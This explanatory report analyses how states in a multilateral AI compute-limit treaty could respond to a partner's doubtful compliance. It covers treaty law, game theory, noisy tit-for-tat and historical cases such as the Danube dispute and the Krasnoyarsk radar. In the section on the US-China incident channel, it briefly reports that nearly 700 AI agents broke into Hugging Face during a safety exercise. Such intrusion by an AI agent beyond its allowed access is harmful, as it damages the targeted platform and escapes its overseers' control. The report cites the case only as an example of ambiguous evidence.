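# When a partner's compliance is doubtful: leaving, holding or shrinking a multilateral AI agreement

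## What doubtful compliance means and what AI arrangements exist

In a multilateral AI agreement, several states accept common limits on artificial intelligence (AI) or common supervision of it. No binding agreement yet limits the computing power of the leading AI states, but researchers have drafted such agreements. Drafters soon face the problem of the doubtful partner, a state that may have stopped keeping its promises, though the others cannot be sure. There is no AI case to learn from, so arguments about how to respond rest on sources of unequal reliability: treaty law, game theory, the history of other treaties and the drafts themselves.

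### Suspicion, proof, refusal and exit

Compliance means doing what an agreement requires. Defection means ceasing to comply, whether openly or secretly, and secret defection is cheating. Compliance is doubtful when the evidence fits both cheating and an innocent explanation. Typical examples are a satellite image of a new building or an unusual electricity bill, which could come from a government that is cheating or from an honest one with a careless contractor.

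Once cheating is proven, the parties can move from disputing the facts to debating the consequences. An open refusal to comply also leaves little to detect. A government that turns inspectors away has openly breached its duty to admit them, but that alone does not prove that it is hiding anything forbidden. Withdrawal means leaving by the procedure the agreement provides, usually after a notice period. A state that withdraws lawfully must comply fully until that period ends, but its departure breaks no promise, even if it alarms the other parties.

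Governments often disagree about which of these situations they face. The United States and China reached a trade truce in Busan in October 2025. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the United States accuses China of failing to ease rare-earth supplies to American firms as it had promised. China has extended its suspension of some export restrictions on the same minerals, but the accusation can still be true, because shipments can stay slow after a government suspends restrictions. An outsider cannot tell from the accusation and the extension alone whether China has broken its promise.

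The other parties have four courses. One is to investigate and wait, continuing to perform their own duties while they ask questions and press for access. The risk of waiting depends on breakout time, which is how long a state needs to reach what the agreement forbids once it stops complying. If an inquiry takes six months and breakout takes three, a cheating state can reach what the agreement forbids before the inquiry ends.

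The other parties can suspend the agreement, which means they stop performing some or all of their duties for a time without ending it. Treaty law allows this mainly in response to a material breach, which is a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A puzzling meter reading is not enough to establish that either has happened.

Members that doubt a partner's compliance can withdraw, or they can continue without that partner as a smaller coalition, the group of states that still apply an agreement after another has left, lost its place or stopped complying. Members of a smaller coalition risk having a free rider, a state that gains from others' restraint without restraining itself. They also risk lock-in, where a partial or temporary arrangement becomes hard to widen, deepen or replace.

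Parties can combine these courses, for example by suspending one duty while inspectors work. Waiting is especially useful when the evidence is ambiguous, because the missing fact may emerge. After proven cheating, the main reason to wait is the hope that the offender will return to compliance.

### Why agreements would count chips

Most proposals for hard limits on AI would limit compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. To train a large model, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The European Union's AI Act already sets a FLOP threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer of such a model has extra duties.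 A draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, would go further and use thresholds to restrict training itself.

Total FLOP equals the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity in use, and the number of seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that from each of 10,000 chips, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and passes 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so with servers and cooling the cluster needs roughly 15 megawatts, as much as a town of 10,000 homes.

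This is why chips are easier to monitor than the other ingredients of AI. A trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, while a chip is a physical object with a maker and a buyer. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, so a few companies' records cover much of the world's stock. A large training run also brings thousands of chips together in buildings with conspicuous power lines.

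The count still has gaps. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that American licences allow them, because China was building its own. Chips from Chinese factories do not appear in American sales records. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in overseas data centres, a practice that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November 2026, and a count by territory would credit those chips to the wrong country. Verification, the collection and checking of evidence about whether parties comply, therefore needs more than a list of machines.

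### Two games and what doubt does in each

Game theorists model the temptation to cheat with the prisoner's dilemma. Two states each choose whether to comply, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are payoffs to the state in the left-hand column. Only their order matters for the basic dilemma, but fixed numbers make the later reasoning easier to follow.

| | The other complies | The other cheats |
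|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 5 | 1 |

A state that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 if the other state complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other state cheats. Each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so two states that reason this way get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had complied.

In an assurance game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each state prefers to comply if the others do. The dilemma becomes an assurance game if the payoff for cheating alone falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because a government fears that an unsupervised race will end in an accident on its own soil. A state then does better by complying when the others comply (3 against 2), though it still does better by cheating when they cheat (1 against 0). Mutual compliance and mutual cheating are both stable, and which one the states reach depends on what they believe about each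 other.

If a state assigns probability *p* to its partner's compliance, complying yields 3*p* on average in either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating yields 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. That exceeds 3*p* at every value of *p*, so a state has no reason to comply in a single round, even with a perfect inspection report. In the assurance game, cheating yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so complying is better when *p* exceeds one half.

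Doubt therefore causes different problems in the two games. In the assurance game, suspicion alone can wreck an agreement that everyone wants to keep. If an ambiguous report lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0.4, an honest state stops complying even though its partner never cheated, and the best remedy is better information. In the prisoner's dilemma, information helps only if cheating has consequences. Suppose the parties detect cheating with probability *q* and then impose a penalty worth *F*. Complying becomes the better choice, whatever the other state does, once *qF* is greater than 2, the gap between 5 and 3. A penalty of 4 is enough only if cheats expect to be caught more than half the time. Repeated dealings can also deter cheating, because a state that cheats today may lose cooperation later.

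It is unclear which game AI most resembles, and the public record fits both. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests that the government values being ahead whatever the other side does. Yet KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump, announcing "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping in November 2026, said of the technology that "it may be too super". Speeches are poor evidence of what a government would do in secret, and officials within one government may have different payoffs.

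### Five invented states

This report uses an invented example throughout. Five states agree to cap the compute that anyone on their territory may use in a training run, and they admit inspectors to their data centres. State A holds 40 per cent of the five states' AI chips, B holds 30 per cent, and C, D and E hold 10 per cent each. Inspectors find unexplained power use at a site in B. The cause might be a hidden training run, but it might also be a failing cooling system, a factory on the same power line, or chips running existing models, which the cap allows.

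So far the evidence is ambiguous. If inspectors enter the site and find logs of a run above the cap, they have proof of cheating. If B locks the gate, it openly refuses to comply. If B gives the notice the agreement requires and leaves when the notice period ends, it withdraws.

In a variant, the same reading comes from a site in E. The evidence is equally strong, but the stakes change. The remaining parties would hold 70 per cent of the chips if B left and 90 per cent if E left. If each state used all its chips for one forbidden run of a given size, and the chips were equally good, E would need three times as long as B. A response that makes sense against E may therefore be reckless or too weak against B.

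### The arrangements that exist

No arrangement between states today resembles the five-state agreement. The main ones, as of early December 2026, are these.

| Arrangement | Parties | Legally binding? | What can others verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | No treaty; both governments announced it in statements | Whether meetings and messages happen |
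| Understanding on human control of military AI, November 2026 | United States, China | No; it is unwritten | Neither side has announced a method |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | States that ratify it | Yes, once in force for them | Parties' reports; no inspections |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 founding signatories | A treaty founding an organisation | No known limit on AI to verify |
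| San Francisco declaration, November 2026 | United States and nine partners | A political pledge | No known inspections |
| AI summit declarations, since 2023 | Varying groups of states | No | Very little, since the aims are general |

The US-China dialogue matters most for a compute limit, because the two countries lead in AI. In September 2026 their delegations held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which kinds of incident the channel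 would cover or what a notification would contain.

That vagueness matters because an AI incident can look like an attack. The US broadcaster VOA cites a case in which nearly 700 agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents ran on models from the American company OpenAI. If the target had been Chinese infrastructure, Beijing would have had evidence that fitted both a hostile act and an accident, much like the inspectors in B. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

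The channel was still unfinished by mid-November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports a speech in which Bessent said the two sides "are establishing" it and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control and named no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Centrum.cz also asks whether one approval for a whole operation would count as human involvement, or whether a commander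 would have to confirm every strike. Without an answer, two honest governments could each believe the other was in breach. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next session. No public account of the session's results had surfaced by early December. The visible results from November were therefore an oral understanding and Trump's announcement of guardrails, for which he gave neither content nor a timetable. A state can hardly cheat on a dialogue, but it can stop attending or withhold a promised warning. Only the withheld warning would be hard to detect.

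The two governments also disagree about where this should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

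Among the wider arrangements, the Council of Europe's convention comes closest to ordinary treaty law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, lets parties exempt national security activities, and sets no limit on compute. Parties report on their own conduct to a conference of the parties. China did not take part in the negotiations.

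China has sponsored an organisation of its own. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. It lists cooperation and safe development as aims but doesn't mention any cap or inspection. The United States has gathered a different group. etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) reports that Washington and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, pledged in San Francisco to protect sensitive AI technology and supply chains. A Chinese spokeswoman objected to closed "small circles". None of the founders that Xinhua names belongs to the San Francisco group, so a compute agreement covering both blocs would have to start outside these two groups.

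Summit declarations have more members but less content. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised serious risks from advanced AI but did not commit its members to any measurable limit. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

The most checkable promises of late 2026 are between companies and a government, not between states. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The agreement may in time give Washington better knowledge of its own laboratories, but it gives Beijing no right to see the audits.

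Some people demand much more, as in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and US Representative Yassamin Ansari's call in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. These appeals do not bind any state. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

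## What international law permits after a breach

No existing AI arrangement sets a compute limit that a state could break. But if the five states in the example put their limit in a binding treaty that did not specify the consequences of a breach, default rules would apply. Most of these rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make, apply and end written treaties.

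Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the other parties respond only to a material breach. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". The second test depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation, so a training run slightly over the cap would probably count, while a late annual report probably would not.

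The duty to admit inspectors is probably essential too, because the parties could not trust the cap without it. If B keeps inspectors out, the others may be able to prove a material breach without proving that B has trained anything.

### Who may respond, and towards whom

If all the other parties agree, they can suspend or terminate the treaty, either between themselves and the offender or among everyone. B has no vote, so A, C, D and E could expel B and keep the agreement in force among themselves. But any one of the four can block the decision, and E might do so if it depends on B for trade.

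A party specially affected by the breach can act alone, but only to suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. As B's closest rival, A has a plausible claim to be specially affected, but this would not help it much with the cap. A owes the cap to all four partners, so a training run that exceeded it would also break A's promise to C, D and E. A could suspend duties that it performs separately for each partner, such as sending B its chip inventory or admitting inspectors from B.

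Any party other than the offender may go further and suspend the treaty between itself and all the other parties, if the treaty is one where a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position on further performance. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example. If a compute cap is a treaty of this kind, A could lift its own cap after a proven breach by B without asking C, D or E. C, D and E could do the same, so one breach could lawfully bring down the whole agreement.

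### Does one breach free everyone?

The case for treating a compute cap like a disarmament treaty is that each state holds back because the others do. A forbidden run gives B a capability that the others have given up, and B's lead may grow for as long as they comply. B's cheating therefore clearly changes a complying state's position. In both of the games described earlier, it cuts that state's payoff from 3 to 0, and the state's best reply is to cheat as well, for a payoff of 1.

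The contrary view assumes that the parties adopted the cap for a different reason, which is that any very large run might end in a catastrophic accident. A run by A would then add to the danger from B's run without offsetting anything. In the payoff table, complying alone might now be worth 1 and joint cheating 0, because two unsupervised runs are more likely to go wrong than one. A would therefore do better to keep to the cap even after B had broken it. Such a cap resembles a pollution treaty, where restraint by the other parties is still useful after one of them pollutes.

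A weaker objection is that the breach must change the position of *every* party, while D and E have few chips and may never have meant to race anyone. But Article 60 refers to the character of the treaty, not to each member's ambitions, and D and E also gave up a freedom in return for the others' restraint.

Much therefore depends on the purpose the parties write into the treaty. A government that shares Bessent's view that its laboratories must stay ahead would accept a cap only in exchange for its rivals' restraint. A cap between such governments very probably belongs with the disarmament treaties. If the text mentions only accidents, that classification is much more doubtful. No court has ruled on this for an AI treaty, so drafters would be unwise to leave it open.

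### Notice and delay

A party that wants to use one of these rights must first notify the others in writing, stating the measure it proposes and its reasons. Under Article 65 of the Convention it must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no other party objects, it can go ahead.

B would surely object. The parties must then seek a settlement by negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, any party can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. The two sides have about four months to appoint five conciliators, who then have twelve months to write a non-binding report. If everyone uses the full time, the report comes about 31 months after A's notice, while the 10,000-chip cluster described earlier would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days.

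The articles do not specify what A may do in the meantime, but they allow it to revoke a notice before the notice takes effect. A can therefore announce a suspension to pressure B, then revoke the notice if B opens the site.

Under Article 45, a state can no longer rely on a breach if it knows the facts and then accepts, expressly or by its conduct, that the treaty continues. A runs little risk of this by investigating and waiting while B's power use remains unexplained, because A does not yet know the facts. Once A has logs that prove a forbidden run, it should at least reserve its rights in writing.

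During a suspension, Article 72 requires the parties to avoid acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. A could stop sending B its chip inventory and start again a year later. But if A trained a model above the cap, the model would still exist after the suspension ended, and the old limit might no longer make sense.

### Leaving, and agreements among a few

A state can withdraw even if no party has breached the treaty, but it needs a right to do so. Drafters usually include that right in the treaty. If they haven't, a state can leave with the consent of all the parties. Otherwise it must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. If C left in this way because it distrusted B, C would have to keep complying until the notice period ended. The treaty would normally stay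 in force for the remaining parties, even if there were fewer of them than it had needed to enter into force.

The remaining states could also change their obligations among themselves. Article 41 lets some of the parties modify a treaty as between themselves alone, and Article 58 lets them suspend its provisions. Unless the treaty expressly allows such a change, the treaty must not forbid it, and the change must not affect the other parties' rights or duties or defeat the treaty's purpose. A, C, D and E could therefore agree to stricter inspections of one another while they wait for B's explanation. They could not use these articles to lift the cap among themselves, because B is still entitled to have them observe it.

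### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would be unlawful if it were not a response to another state's unlawful act. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts draw on them as evidence of general international law. Suspension under Article 60 temporarily changes what the parties owe each other, whereas a countermeasure leaves the duty in place but excuses a state for not performing it.

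Before taking countermeasures, A must call on B to comply, tell B that it has decided to take them and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights before giving notice. The countermeasures must aim to bring B back into compliance, not to punish B. A may not use force, and it must choose reversible measures where it can. It must stop once B has ended the breach and made good the damage.

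The response must also be proportionate to the injury, though tribunals judge this loosely. In the 1970s France refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States responded by barring Air France from Los Angeles. The Commission recounts that the arbitrators accepted the heavier American measure, partly because of the principle at stake.

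A countermeasure need not concern the duty that B broke, so A could suspend its performance of an unrelated agreement with B. That would be better than exceeding the cap, because a countermeasure excuses A's breach only toward B, and exceeding the cap would also wrong C, D and E.

There is also some doubt about who may take countermeasures. An injured state clearly may, and under Article 42 of the Commission's articles every party counts as injured if the breach radically changes all their positions. The argument about the character of a compute cap therefore matters here too. If breaching the cap does not have that effect, C, D and E may have to rely on a right of uninjured states to take countermeasures, and the Commission called practice on that point embryonic.

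The greatest risk is being wrong about the facts. A state that relies on its own assessment of a breach "acts at its peril", in the Commission's words. If B's electricity turned out to be powering a faulty cooling system, A would be the state that had broken the law, even if its mistake was honest.

Retorsion avoids this risk because it involves only unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid or refusing to sell chips that the government never agreed to supply. A government can take these steps on suspicion alone.

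### Hungary leaves too early

Claims of prior breach have a poor record before the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), both sides made such a claim and both claims failed. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of locks on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its share of the works, and Czechoslovakia began "Variant C", a diversion of the river on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later, arguing in part that Variant C was a material breach. Czechoslovakia dammed the river that October and took 80 to 90 per cent of the water for the diversion.

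The judges held that Hungary had tried to terminate the treaty too early. Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water, not while it was building works that it could still abandon. Hungary's own earlier breach had also helped to cause Czechoslovakia's. Slovakia, which inherited the dispute, argued that the diversion, known as Variant C, was a countermeasure against Hungary. The judges agreed that Hungary had acted unlawfully, but found that seizing control of a shared river was a disproportionate response. They also held that the treaty remained in force despite both countries' breaches.

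Partners in a compute treaty could easily make the same mistake. If the treaty limits only training runs, B may build a data centre large enough for a forbidden run without breaching it, and partners who terminate when they see the building would be acting before any breach, as Hungary did. The distinction between preparing for a breach and committing one also protects A, which could buy chips and build its own data centres as insurance, as long as it trained nothing above the cap. Inspectors would then have ambiguous evidence about A as well.

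The Court also held that a breach is a ground for ending a treaty only if it is a material breach of that treaty. If B withheld minerals it had promised under a separate trade deal, the others might be able to take countermeasures, but they could not terminate the compute cap for that reason.

Hungary also pleaded a fundamental change of circumstances, which Article 62 of the Vienna Convention recognises as a ground for leaving a treaty. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. Hungary pointed to the end of communism, the project's falling profitability and new environmental knowledge. The judges thought none of this sufficient and said the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

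*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how Article 62 might apply to a compute limit. It describes a likely case in which a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That would be a strong political reason to leave, but the legal case looks weak after the Danube judgment. Drafters of an AI treaty would almost certainly foresee that an outsider might catch up, and the paper itself discusses the possibility. The members' duties would also stay the same, since a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would not change if an outsider ignored it. Obeying the cap would only become a greater disadvantage, and Hungary's complaint about profitability failed for much the same reason.

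### Greece looks for a breach afterwards

In a 1995 accord, Greece promised not to block what is now North Macedonia from joining international organisations under a provisional name. In 2008 Greece objected to the country's admission to NATO. In the International Court of Justice case *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), Greece argued that its neighbour had broken the accord first. It relied on material breach, countermeasures and the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, a claimed general principle that a state may withhold performance from a partner that does not perform.

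The judges placed the burden of proof on Greece and examined its complaints, which included school textbooks, billboards, the name of an airport and bad faith in negotiations. Greece proved one breach, an army regiment's use of a forbidden symbol in 2004, which ended that year after Greece complained. The breach was not material, and Greece could not show that it had acted in 2008 because of it. All three defences failed, and the judges left open whether the *exceptio* exists in international law at all. One of the judges, Simma (2011), agreed with that result in a separate opinion, *Application of Interim Accord*, and pointed to the single, isolated breach.

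The Court required "clear and convincing evidence" of bad faith rather than "disputable inferences", a standard it adopted from an older tribunal. It did not set this standard for every kind of breach, but A would be rash to expect a much easier test for an accusation as serious as secret training. For now, the electricity reading from B supports only a disputable inference. A should also complain as soon as it sees the reading, because several of Greece's allegations concerned matters it had not properly raised with its neighbour before the NATO summit.

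Yet the judges declared that Greece had violated the accord but ordered no further remedy. A government that feared losing an AI race might accept such a ruling, and it would probably worry more about how C, D and E reacted.

### What A can do about B

A can lawfully respond to a breach only if one has occurred, and its only evidence is an ambiguous power reading. The routes would apply to B as follows.

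| Route | On the power reading alone | If logs prove a run above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension or termination by all the others | Closed | Open if A, C, D and E all agree |
| Suspension by a specially affected party | Closed | Probably open to A, for duties it owes B separately |
| Suspension by any party | Closed | Open if the cap works like a disarmament treaty |
| Withdrawal | Open only if the treaty provides or implies a right to leave | The same, with no shorter notice |
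| Changed circumstances | Closed | Very doubtful, since inspections show that the parties foresaw cheating |
| Stricter checks among A, C, D and E | Open | Open |
| Countermeasures | At A's own risk | Open if proportionate |
| Retorsion | Open | Open |

The same answers hold if the reading comes from E, except that a proportionate response might be milder, since E has far fewer chips.

Requiring a breach prevents a state that regrets signing from citing mere suspicion, such as unusual electricity use, as grounds to stop complying. But it also protects a state that cheats competently, because that state can keep the evidence ambiguous until its prohibited training run is over. Courts are too slow to help in such a case. North Macedonia filed its case against Greece at the International Court of Justice in November 2008 and received judgment in December 2011. The Court also can't hear a case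 unless both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

A's best legal move is therefore to ask for access under the treaty. B must then explain the reading or refuse, and a refusal is a breach that A can prove without logs. This works only if the treaty gives inspectors a clear right to enter the site. If B may lawfully refuse, A is left with the same doubt as before. A government can also assert a material breach, as the United States did when it suspended the INF missile treaty with Russia in 2019, but it then bears the risk of being wrong.

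### Pledges, and states outside the Convention

The Vienna Convention applies only to written agreements governed by international law. It doesn't cover summit declarations or political pledges, so a state that breaks one commits no legal breach, and its partners can stop complying the same day without a legal ground. However, they can't take countermeasures. If B broke a political pledge to cap its compute, A could refuse to sell it chips, but it could not withhold rights that B holds under a binding trade treaty.

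An oral agreement can be binding under general international law, and Article 3 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties preserves that possibility. But neither Washington nor Beijing has presented the November understanding on military AI as a legal commitment, so it is safer to treat it as a political one.

The Convention has 119 parties, including China, Russia, Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the Netherlands. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. France, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates are not parties either.

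Customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as law, fills much of the gap. In the Danube case, the Convention did not apply directly because both states had ratified it only after their 1977 treaty, but the Court applied its rules on breach and changed circumstances as largely customary. The Court recorded the two states' agreement that the procedure in Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflects custom and contains some principles based on good faith. On the length of notice, it quoted its own earlier opinion, which left the matter to consultation and negotiation in each case, and it did not hold that custom includes the fixed three-month wait. A compute treaty between the United States and China would therefore have fairly settled rules on what counts as a material breach but no settled timetable for responding to one, unless the two governments wrote their own.

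## The case for keeping the agreement whole

While B's power reading remains unexplained, A may lawfully investigate and wait. Chayes and Chayes make the best-known argument for doing so in *On Compliance* (1993), an article they later expanded into a book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They think governments seldom break treaties on purpose. If they are right, most suspicious evidence has a cause the parties can fix, and a state that retaliates at once will usually hurt a partner that meant to comply.

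### Why willing states fall short

Chayes and Chayes trace most non-compliance to unclear terms, a lack of capacity and the time that large changes take. A compute cap could run into all of these. Suppose the cap limits a "training run" but the text doesn't specify whether that includes the operations a developer later uses to refine the same model. B might count those operations separately in good faith, while A adds them to the original total and finds a breach. More detailed drafting would help, though Chayes and Chayes warn that detail creates its own loopholes.

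Capacity matters because governments would sign the cap but companies would own many of the chips. B would have to pass a law, hire people who understand data centres and find out what its own companies are doing. Even strong states manage this badly. Iraq's secret nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both governments had agreed to control such exports. The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after states signed it, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the main gases. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help.

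Punishment does little about any of these causes. Chayes and Chayes prefer to settle disputed terms, help states that lack capacity and make everyone's conduct easier to see. They describe consultation as a process in which the suspected state has to give reasons and its partners test each one, until it runs out of excuses and must either comply or defy the treaty openly. If B blames a failing cooling system, inspectors can ask for the repair records and then for a visit, which leaves A with an explanation, a refusal or proof.

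This view has less evidence behind it than its influence suggests. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how often states comply with treaties in general, and their claim that states tend to comply is a working assumption. They also expect states to demand stricter compliance where security is at stake, and they accept that a flagrant violation by a major party might bring a treaty down. A hidden training run in B would come close to meeting both exceptions.

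### How one false alarm starts a feud

Game theory offers an argument for patience that holds even if every state is selfish. A simple strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, in which a player complies in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It works poorly when there is noise, meaning that actions go wrong or the other player misreads them. For example, A and B might both be playing tit-for-tat when A mistakes B's broken cooling system for a forbidden run.

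| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies | Complies, but A believes it defected |
| 2 | Defects in reply | Complies |
| 3 | Complies | Defects in reply |
| 4 | Defects in reply | Complies |

The alternation continues until another error interrupts it (Hutter, 2023, *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). With the payoffs used earlier, each state gets 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 it would get from steady compliance. Another error may return both states to compliance or lead both to defect. In the long run, they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four combinations of complying and defecting, which gives them an average of 2.25. Rarer errors lengthen the good and bad spells equally, so the average stays the same. Molander (1985) found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*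 that tit-for-tat's performance collapses however rare errors are.

Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity. A generous player always complies after its partner has complied, and after a defection it still complies with some probability *q*. If *q* is too low, feuds last a long time, and if it is too high, the partner can cheat at a profit. The highest safe value is

*q* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}

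*T* is the payoff for defecting while the other complies (5), *R* the payoff when both comply (3), *P* the payoff when both defect (1) and *S* the payoff for complying alone (0). The expression with *R* − *S* limits *q* to guard against a partner that cheats once and then complies. Such a partner gains 5 − 3 = 2 by cheating, then loses 3 − 0 = 3 in the next round if the generous player retaliates. Retaliating two times in three makes the expected loss 2, which cancels the gain, so *q* can be at most 1 − 2/3, or one third. The other expression guards against a partner that cheats in every round, and its limit is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or one half. The lower limit applies, so a player can safely forgive one defection in three.

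When both players forgive at that rate, a false alarm leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. A government is unlikely to decide at random whether to forgive. It could deter single defections equally well with a milder response that it always carries out, which lowers the offender's payoff by 2 instead of 3.

The result is sensitive to *T*, the payoff for cheating. If *T* were 6 instead of 5, the formula would give 1 − 3/3, or zero, and no amount of forgiveness would be safe. The formula also assumes that errors are rare and that the game goes on long enough for later rounds to count about as much as the current one. A government that expects the first state past the cap to win a lasting advantage would reject the second assumption.

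Other strategies base forgiveness on a longer record. Hutter's version of tit-for-tat counts how often the partner defects after the player has complied, and keeps complying as long as the count is not significantly higher than the known error rate would produce. If 5 per cent of actions go wrong, it tolerates nine apparent defections in 100 rounds but not ten. But a compute treaty would produce only a few serious alarms in its lifetime, and at first nobody would know how many to expect from honest states.

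A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that contrition restores cooperation faster than generosity when the other players have also adapted to noise. B could act contritely if one of its companies had broken the cap without its knowledge. But if B had done nothing wrong, it would have nothing to be contrite about and would see A's punishment as unprovoked.

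### A radar in the wrong place

Real governments have been far more patient than tit-for-tat allows. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Large early-warning radars could help guide such defences, so the treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Soviet territory. In 1983 the United States accused it of a gross violation.

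Moscow replied that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty permitted. This was untrue, and at least some Soviet officials knew it. In an internal note of December 1986, which George Washington University has published, they acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty and that Moscow had repeatedly given the Americans this explanation.

The United States stayed in the treaty but pressed Moscow to remove the radar. In August 1988 it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, and it threatened to call the radar a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. A month earlier, Moscow had offered to dismantle the radar if Washington promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years (*Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, Los Angeles Times). Moscow dropped that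 condition in September 1989. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2019) attributes the change to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for a treaty reducing long-range nuclear forces. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation that October, and American officials saw the first signs of demolition in May 1990, nearly seven years after the accusation.

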